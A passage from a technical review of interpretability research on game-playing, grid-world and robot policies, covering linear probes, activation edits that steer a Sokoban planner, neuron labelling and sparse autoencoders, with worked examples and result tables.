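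For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained a linear probe on every layer. They then repeated this with scrambled boards, moving the contents of every cell to another cell in the same way each time. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. If the network only copied the board from layer to layer, probes should do about as well on the scrambled boards. They therefore report *selectivity*, the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

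Selectivity was high for most of the patterns that help a player connect. It was lower for ladders, which are races along the edge of the board, because probes could detect them easily even on scrambled boards. Patterns were easiest to read in the final layers when they could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when the position was less urgent.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could *play* the patterns. For a bridge, they set up boards where the opponent attacks one of the two cells and the agent loses unless it answers in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. But in 25% of the tests for dead cells and similar useless moves, it filled a cell that couldn't affect the result.

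The agent's training rewards explain much of this failure. It earned the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, and in one winning position it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Once a win is secure, whether a cell is dead often doesn't matter to the choice of move, because a wasted move doesn't reduce the reward.

During training, the agent began to pass these tests before probe accuracy for the concepts improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the concepts first and the network learned them by imitating the search. But a search can find the only move that avoids immediate defeat without using the concept of a bridge. They acknowledge that every test of a connecting pattern could be described as blocking an opponent who is about to win. They also didn't check whether the agent made its mistakes on the same boards where the probe failed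 to detect the pattern.

### Concepts that are readable before training

McGrath and colleagues didn't release AlphaZero's network, so other researchers have needed substitutes. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns in a similar way. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained their own agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards.

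The probes tested for four concepts: having more material, being able to capture the opponent's queen, having a checkmate available and being in check. Each probe used half a million positions from the agents' own games, with a fifth held back for testing. On the smaller board, material became readable first, then the threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training and checkmate after about 50. Being in check was only weakly readable even at the end of training, although the agent had learned to draw almost every game, the best possible result on that board.

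On the larger board, probes could detect material and available checkmates in the network even before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input past each block unchanged. Without the untrained network as a baseline, it would have looked as if the agent had learned these two concepts.

### How a probe can compute the concept itself

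A linear probe can accurately read a concept from a network that never computes it. In the corridor, let $\ell = 1$ if the door is locked and $k = 1$ if the agent has the key, and suppose the network's activations contain both numbers but never combine them. A probe for "the agent still needs the key" can compute $\ell - k$ and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5. It will always be right, but only because the probe itself combines the two numbers. If the observation also contains $\ell$ and $k$, a probe on the observation will do just as well, so comparing the two probes reveals the problem.

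That baseline isn't always enough. No weighted sum of $\ell$ and $k$ can detect whether *exactly one* of them is 1, so a probe on the observation fails. But suppose the untrained network has a unit with the arbitrary weights

$$h = \max(0,\ 0.7\ell + 0.4k - 0.5)$$

A linear probe can now use $2\ell + k - 5h$:

| Locked ($\ell$) | Has the key ($k$) | $h$ | $2\ell + k - 5h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
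| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

A probe can read a concept perfectly from a unit that was never trained to detect it. A large untrained network contains many such units, and a probe can pick out the ones that help. Only testing a probe on the untrained network would show that the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on training.

A more powerful probe is more likely to compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to read the board from a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes made many errors, while small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. This result doesn't show how much of the computation the probes did themselves. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player to move or the opponent,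 instead of as black or white, so the network did encode the board in a form that a linear probe could read.

As another check, both chess studies gave positions random labels, and the probes scored about zero. Even a very powerful probe should fail on new positions in this test, because when every position has its own random label, nothing the probe learns from one applies to another. The check therefore mainly catches mistakes such as using the same positions for training and testing.

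A *control task* labels inputs by an arbitrary but consistent rule. For example, researchers could pick 32 squares at random and label a position "yes" whenever the white king stands on one of them. A probe can learn this rule and apply it to new positions. If it scores as well on this rule as on "the king is safe", its king-safety score is weak evidence that the network has organised its activations around that concept. Lovering and colleagues adapted their scrambled boards from Hewitt and Liang's work on such controls.

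The training and test data should also come from separate episodes. Suppose each episode of DoorKey has its own arrangement of walls, and researchers probe for whether the door was locked at the start. If steps from one episode appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn which wall arrangement goes with which answer. It will then score well even if the activations contain nothing about locks, and it will fail on a new arrangement.

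McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions but didn't keep all positions from the same game on one side of the train-test split. This probably matters little for numerical concepts, since they sampled 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average. The risk is greater for rare yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a pawn can't move without exposing its king. These situations can last for several moves, so similar examples from one game may end up in both the training and test sets.

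Held-out human games still resemble the other human games in the sample, so a concept and a coincidental feature can occur together in all of them, as the locked doors and the colour red did in the corridor. One way to separate them is to test on a different kind of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) does this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

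### Labelling single neurons

A linear probe can combine activations from a whole layer. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) instead looked for a description of each neuron in small networks that had learned blackjack and Lunar Lander.

They began with simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's total is 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground". They recorded each neuron in the second hidden layer over 10,000 states and counted it as active whenever its value was above zero. They then searched for the logical formula that best matched the states in which the neuron was active. The match is the Jaccard similarity:

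$$J = \frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{states where either holds}}$$

Trying every formula would take too long, so the algorithm keeps the ten best candidates, combines them using "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best results and repeats, building formulas of up to five concepts. One neuron in the Lunar Lander policy matched the formula "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground".

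High similarity can be misleading when a formula is nearly always true. If a neuron and a formula are each positive in a share $p$ of states, independently of each other, both are positive in $p^2$ of states and at least one is in $2p - p^2$, so $J = p/(2-p)$. This is 0.33 for $p = 0.5$ but 0.82 for $p = 0.9$. One blackjack neuron scored 0.89 for "the player's total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. Another scored 0.89 for "the dealer shows a 7, 8, 9 or 10", which is true only about half the time with an ordinary deck, so the second label is much better supported.

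Jiang and colleagues checked their labels by changing the input so that a neuron's formula was no longer true. The table shows their three examples from blackjack, where the player can "hit" to take another card or "stick" to stop.

| Neuron's label | Similarity | Change to the input | Neuron's value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player's total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | total from 20 to 14 | 2.04 to −1.03 | stick to hit |
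| player's total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | total from 6 to 17 | 2.04 to −6.89 | hit to stick |
| dealer's card is 7 to 10 | 0.89 | card from 9 to 5 | 1.07 to −0.92 | hit to stick |

Each neuron switched off as its label predicted, which is good evidence for the labels, at least in these three cases. The action changed too, but this doesn't show that the neurons caused the actions, because changing the cards also affects every other neuron. Any competent player would stick on 20 and hit on 14, so the network's action would probably have changed even if the labelled neuron had no effect on it.

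The connection weights give a better idea of what a neuron contributes. When the total is 20, the first neuron in the table has a value of 2.044, and its weights are 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting. It therefore raises the estimated value of sticking relative to hitting by $2.044 \times (0.371 - 0.157) = 0.44$. Whether that decides the action depends on what the other neurons contribute. Switching off this neuron while leaving the cards unchanged would be a direct test.

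## Does the policy act on the concepts that a probe finds?

A probe can detect a concept that the policy never uses. Its score shows only that the activations correlate with the concept, even when the concept is about the agent's own future moves. To find out whether the policy uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the agent does. In a concept layer, they could overwrite the unit named "locked", but an ordinary network has no such unit, so they use the probe to choose which activations to change.

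### How to edit an activation

A linear probe gives each value of a concept a score, $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ contains the probe's weights for that value. The simplest edit adds $w$ to $h$, which raises the score by $\|w\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights. The size of this edit depends on how large the weights happen to be. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead make the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen target $\alpha$:

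$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}\,\max\big(0,\ \alpha - w \cdot h\big)$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 0)$, so the score is 3. Adding $w$ gives $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28. To reach a score of 10, the second method adds only 7/25 of $w$, giving $(1.84, 1.12)$.

An edit to a policy's activations may be too weak to change what the agent does. An edit that is too strong produces activations that never occurred in training, and the agent may start acting at random. A change of action by itself is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses the concept. Researchers check whether the agent takes the action that the edit should produce, and compare the result with the effect of edits of the same size in random directions.

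### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues tested a Sokoban agent in this way. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

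The researchers probed for two concepts at every square:

- agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push a box rightward across three squares, for example, the box push direction is "right" on all three. Each square's value changes once the box has left it.

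The main probes read only the 32 numbers at a single square, so they have $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights. A probe this small can't compute a route, because it reads nothing from the rest of the board. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Giving them the surrounding squares as well made little difference, which suggests that the network had already brought the relevant information to each square.

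### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. When they drew the decoded push directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

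The routes also changed. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route for the box. In other levels, the routes for two boxes initially ended at the same target, and then one changed to end at another. When the researchers built a wall across a planned route during play, the arrows moved to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

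These are selected examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but measurements over many levels support part of the account. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as the ticks passed.

They also built levels where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent still needs to enter. The agent needed no extra time to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps when the corridor was 14 squares long. A search that works back from the far end a few squares at a time would produce this pattern.

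### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

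The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded, across 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route. The control edits used random probes, scaled to a similar size. Each figure is an average over five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
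| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. The random probes' success rates also varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes drive the agent away from it, whatever the disturbance represents.

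Removing the "never" part of the edit lowered the success rate much more for the agent's route than for the box's route, which fits this explanation. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never".

Results on another set of 200 levels make damage a less likely explanation, because the edits improved the agent's play, which random damage should rarely do. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, because it always pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor that it still needed. The researchers added a single direction to its plan, either for the agent to step into the corridor or for the box to go another way. The agent then solved levels, much as it did when it had extra time to think. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's path did no better than a random edit.

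*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used this study, which Chung also worked on, to test automated research. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The teams had no access to the published findings or the internet. On average, they recovered 8.3 of 11 findings, or about 75%. A simpler research system built on the same models recovered at most 19%, so memory of the published paper is unlikely to explain the teams' success. The teams were better at finding concepts with probes than at changing behaviour with edits, and they missed the bidirectional search.

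### Edits in harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection. They edited only the square where the agent, box or target currently was. The table shows how well each probe predicted its concept and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. F1, the accuracy measure used earlier for object lists, is given here as a percentage.

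| Concept | Probe F1 | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

In the "best case" column, an edit to a box direction counts as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. These edits often failed when the new direction would have pushed a box somewhere it couldn't be recovered from.

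The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on either probe rarely worked. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether edits based on it would control the agent.

Differences in method may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found 7.1% for the agent's direction, while Bush and colleagues found success rates of over 90%. Bush and colleagues used levels with a ready alternative route and edited many squares along the short route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square, and the rest of the plan still contradicted that change. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

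### Reading the plan without a probe

The same group then examined the network's individual channels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is a map of one of those numbers across the board. They found that many channels each represent a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels", which contain the plan.

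Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Editing the channels directly also gave more control over the agent's movements than editing along the probes' directions, raising the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53.2% figure still understates the influence of the agent-movement channels, because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push boxes. For box movements, the improvement from 82.5% to 86.3% was within the margin of error.

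The channels made it possible to study how the network builds a plan. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. The researchers could therefore look up how each path channel affects its neighbours:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets start short path segments next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They favour straight lines, because the weights for turning are smaller.
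3. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked segment and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

This confirms the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues inferred from pictures of decoded plans. It also revises a 2024 conclusion by Taufeeque and colleagues, who suggested with low confidence that the network doesn't compare alternative plans.

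The researchers tested parts of this mechanism with further edits. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when they removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other. To test the erasing of blocked routes, they changed the negative values to positive ones. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 49% for those that store near-future moves.

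The mechanism also explains why the agent tends to take short routes. It usually picks the route that connects a box to a target first, and a shorter route normally connects sooner. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, that each lacked two squares. It completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, it chose the shorter one. So the agent appears to prefer short routes, but the network doesn't compare their lengths.

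The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different starting points. They studied only the DRC design and only Sokoban, and they did not explain some behaviour, such as how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. The DRC is unusually easy to interpret because its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network that also plays Sokoban, and preliminary probing results from a small version of Pac-Man.

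### Two simulators that don't choose actions

Some reinforcement-learning systems also contain a world model, a network that learns to predict what the environment will do next. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the symbols for the next frame. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. In both systems, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions, so a concept inside the world model may have no counterpart in the policy.

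The table shows how well linear probes predicted the game state in Breakout, measured by $R^2$ as for the chess probes. A negative value means that a probe did worse than always guessing the average.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

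The ball results are evidence of what the simulators learned, but the paddle and score results are not, because a probe can get those two from the pixels. Small neural networks used as probes did only a little better than linear ones, scoring 0.91 for the ball's horizontal position in both simulators, so most of this information has a nearly linear form. In Pong, linear probes reached about 0.97 for the ball. In Breakout, most of IRIS's result came from its frame compressor. A probe on the compressor's output scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02.

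In Breakout only, Zhang then edited the sixth of the ten layers in IRIS's transformer along the probes' directions. The change in the predicted symbols increased with the size of the edit, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits in a random direction could give the same result. Zhang measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small edits grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, whatever the direction. For evenly spaced sizes starting at zero, the size and its square have a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang reports no control with random directions. Zhang also doesn't report whether an edit for "ball further right" made the simulator draw the ball further right, the equivalent of the tests in Sokoban.

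### Splitting regret into two parts

In Allchin's automata, some agents played badly even though their activations revealed the hidden state. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of failure. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, a general language model with no reward training on this task. It plays a text version of DoorKey on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of four moves.

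The researchers estimated two things from the model's activations. Probes for the agent's position, the key and the door gave a belief $b(s)$ over the states of the game. A second model, fitted to the agent's own choices, estimated how much the agent values each state. Let $U(s,a)$ be the estimated value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The expected regret of the chosen action $a$ is what the agent loses, on average, compared with knowing the state and choosing the best action for it:

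$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\max_{a'} U(s,a')\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[U(s,a)\big] = R + I$$

The belief-action gap $R$ is the loss compared with the best single action for that belief, and $I$ is the value of knowing the true state:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[U(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[U(s,a)\big], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\max_{a'} U(s,a')\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[U(s,a')\big]$$

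Suppose an agent believes that a door is locked with probability 0.7. Fetching the key is worth 1 if the door is locked and 0 otherwise, and trying the door is worth 1 if it is unlocked and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the state would always get 1. If the agent tries the door, it can expect 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.7. It could have expected 0.7 from fetching the key, so $R = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ of the regret comes from choosing the worse action given its belief. The remaining $I = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ comes from not knowing whether the door is locked. If the agent had fetched the key, $R$ would have been zero and $I$ still 0.3.

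Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions, both after the model had finished reasoning and when they forced it to answer immediately. "New states" are states they did not use to train the probes.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
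| Value of information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. In new states, the probe found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that better agreement between belief and action doesn't simply come from a more precise estimate of the state.

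Both halves of this result depend on imperfect estimates. The prompt states the agent's position throughout, so the model can still use it even when a probe on the last few words of its reasoning can't detect it. A high $I$ may therefore reflect a limit of the probe rather than missing information in the model. The value estimates are also weak. In a held-out test, they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. Errors in estimating the model's preferences could explain some of the apparent gap before reasoning.

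### When edits have little effect

The researchers also tried to change the model's action by adding a direction associated with a particular action to the activations for its last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning. The model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Even at the most effective layer, replacing all of these activations with those from another decision produced that decision's action in only 20.8% of cases.

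Changing the text worked much better. Adding a sentence that asserted the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to it in every case where its original preference had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information. The model could recover its original choice from the earlier reasoning, which was still in the text. The probe at this location also predicted how firmly the model had decided, not which action it preferred, so the edits targeted a different property from the one the probe had read.

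*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) more closely compared what a probe can read from a model with what the model does. Three language models, including gpt-oss-20b, moved through five-by-five grids, seeing only the adjacent squares and remembering earlier ones. A linear probe predicted the remaining distance to the goal after each possible move. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move when the probe failed to identify it. Since the models' activations also contained an accurate map of the squares seen so far, the probe may have done part of the distance calculation itself.

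Edits along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. A direction can be good for detecting a concept but bad for editing it. Suppose one activation equals the value of a move plus some background signal, and another equals the background signal alone. A probe can find the value by subtracting the second activation from the first. When the value rises naturally, only the first activation changes. An edit that raises the value along the probe's direction also lowers the second activation, which disturbs anything else that depends on the background signal.

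Luo and colleagues therefore learned their edits from natural changes. They compared activations for pairs of situations that differed only in whether a square was blocked, and estimated how the activations change with the distances. These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits fitted after shuffling the pairs shifted preferences consistently.

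On 100 new grids, the natural edits raised the success rate of the weakest model from 14% to 30%. The other two improved from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%, gains that may be due to chance. The system also replaced moves into known walls with the best valid move according to the probe, which could account for some of the improvement. But the edits' effect on the models' preferences doesn't depend on that replacement. That effect suggests that the edits in DoorKey, which used one of the same models, may have failed partly because of the direction chosen.

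## Can concepts be found without naming them first?

Probes, and methods that choose among named concepts, can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. But an agent may rely on distinctions that nobody put on a list, like the unfamiliar chess concepts that researchers looked for in AlphaZero. One way to look for them is to have an algorithm divide up a network's activations first. Names for the parts then come from a person, a prepared list or another model, and can be wrong in each case.

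### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder takes activation vectors recorded from a finished policy. For each vector, it returns a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the strength of one *feature*. An encoder computes the strengths $f_i$ from the activation vector $h$, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up one fixed direction $u_i$, of length one, per feature:

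$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, u_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength:

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

There are usually several times more features than activations, because a network can represent more facts than it has activations by giving each fact its own direction. Suppose a policy has two activations and represents "next to a wall" by the direction (−0.5, 0.87). A feature with that direction can rebuild it with a strength of 1. Features that each match a single activation would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total, so the penalty is smaller with the dedicated feature.

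The same penalty can merge two concepts. Suppose every locked door is red, and the network represents the two facts by perpendicular directions of length one. Two separate features would need a total strength of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions would need only 1.41. The autoencoder will tend to learn one feature for "locked and red", even if the network computes the two facts separately.

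### A game with a hidden rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to put nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. Each episode uses one of two rules, and every shape belongs in a different bucket under each rule. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but its first move reveals it.

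The policy, a small transformer, first learned to imitate moves from a program and then trained on reward. It often began by trying one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected the move. Tan and colleagues then fitted an autoencoder with more than 8,700 features to the policy's 256 activations. They added a third term to the loss:

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j + \alpha\, \|G(z) - \ell\|^2$$

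Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $G$ is a linear layer that predicts $\ell$, the scores the policy gives to its possible actions.

The researchers supplied the names by labelling each decision with the shape and the bucket that the agent chose. The precision of a feature for a concept is the share of the feature's active decisions for which the concept is true:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(j,c) = P(c = 1 \mid z_j > 0)$$

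Each concept's group contains all the features with a precision of at least 0.8 for that concept. Recall is the share of the concept's decisions on which at least one feature in the group is active.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

A group can be much less precise than its members. Suppose five features are all active on the same 80 decisions to use bucket 2, and each is also active on 20 decisions that don't use it, with no overlap between features. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group is active on 80 decisions that use bucket 2 and 100 that don't, so its precision is 0.44. If the agent uses each bucket about a quarter of the time, the bucket groups in the table are active on nearly half of all decisions, which makes perfect recall easier to reach.

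The chosen bucket is also part of the policy's output, and the third term of the loss trains the features to predict that output. Finding a feature for the hidden rule would be a harder test, because the agent has to infer the rule. One feature was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent testing one of the rules. But the same decisions can be described without a rule, as putting a circle in bucket 1 on an early move. If the feature represents a belief about the rule, switching it on should also change where the agent puts squares and stars. The study doesn't report any such edits.

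### Features in robot policies

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders more thoroughly on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the results show what sparse autoencoders can find in a policy but not what a policy learns from reward.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, took names from a list fixed in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the concept's cases. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes. This is stricter than choosing a name by looking at examples. But a feature for something that isn't on the list stays unnamed,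 and a feature called "bowl grasped" may be inactive 95% of the time the robot holds the bowl.

The researchers also held features at 1.5 times their highest recorded strength while a policy called OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, this made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less. Other features and random directions raised the share by at most eight percentage points. In another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, the edits had the opposite effect. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The name correctly predicted the arm's movement, but strengthening the feature reversed it. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions from trained probes, so they attribute it to how $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions.

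Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to detect failures and had a language model write a short diagnosis of each failure. The diagnosis gave the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. They blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used a vision-language model to name features in OpenVLA. They picked features that were strongest in attempts that mostly failed or mostly succeeded. They gave the model clips of the moments when a feature became stronger, and it described what the clips had in common, such as the gripper hovering near a pot's handle without moving the pot. They then tested how well each description separated new clips with high and low feature activity, using AUROC, the probability that a clip with high activity scores above one with low activity. The descriptions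 averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 after shuffling them among features. One description scored 0.42, while shuffled descriptions scored 0.95 for the same feature.

Some of these features may respond to a difficult task rather than a mistake. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of its attempts to put two pots on a stove, so a feature that was active whenever it tried that task would seem to predict failure.

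### Do the features beat random directions?

In any large set of directions, some will match a concept by chance, so Ahmed and colleagues also applied their naming rule to single activations and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts each method named in a third policy, LingBot-VLA. The two autoencoders differ only in their random starting point. For single activations, which can match a concept by rising or by falling, the table gives the higher of the two counts.

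| Task and type of concept | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder | Single activations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a pot, coming movements | 28 | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| Lifting a pot, current state | 9 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Pressing a bell, coming movements | 11 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| Pressing a bell, current state | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For movements in the bell task, the first autoencoder did no better than single activations and barely better than random directions. The second found 19 concepts, so the random start mattered more than the choice of method. Activations in this part of the network are close to the final movements, which may be why almost any set of directions contains some that match a movement. The autoencoders outperformed the other methods most clearly on the current state in the pot task.

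The comparison favours the autoencoder much more in OpenVLA. Single activations, random directions and an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the network produced no names that held on new episodes. Two autoencoders with different random starts matched fairly well, though only features that had already passed the naming test were compared. They shared 81% to 83% of these features, and 73% of the shared features had the same name in both. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Swann and colleagues that classed at most one in ten features in such policies as general. The others were active in only a few episodes or scenes.

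The features also add little as predictors. In the study by Rogers and colleagues, they predicted whether an attempt would fail with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations. Ahmed and colleagues reported 0.991 and 0.988, respectively, for $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. The advantage of features is that people may be able to read them, so the quality of their names matters.

When two autoencoders disagree, researchers don't have a reliable score for deciding which is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the standard scores for autoencoders fitted to language models. Two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction rather than whether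 the features meant anything. On several of the others, a different design scored best for each random start.

### Grouping whole states

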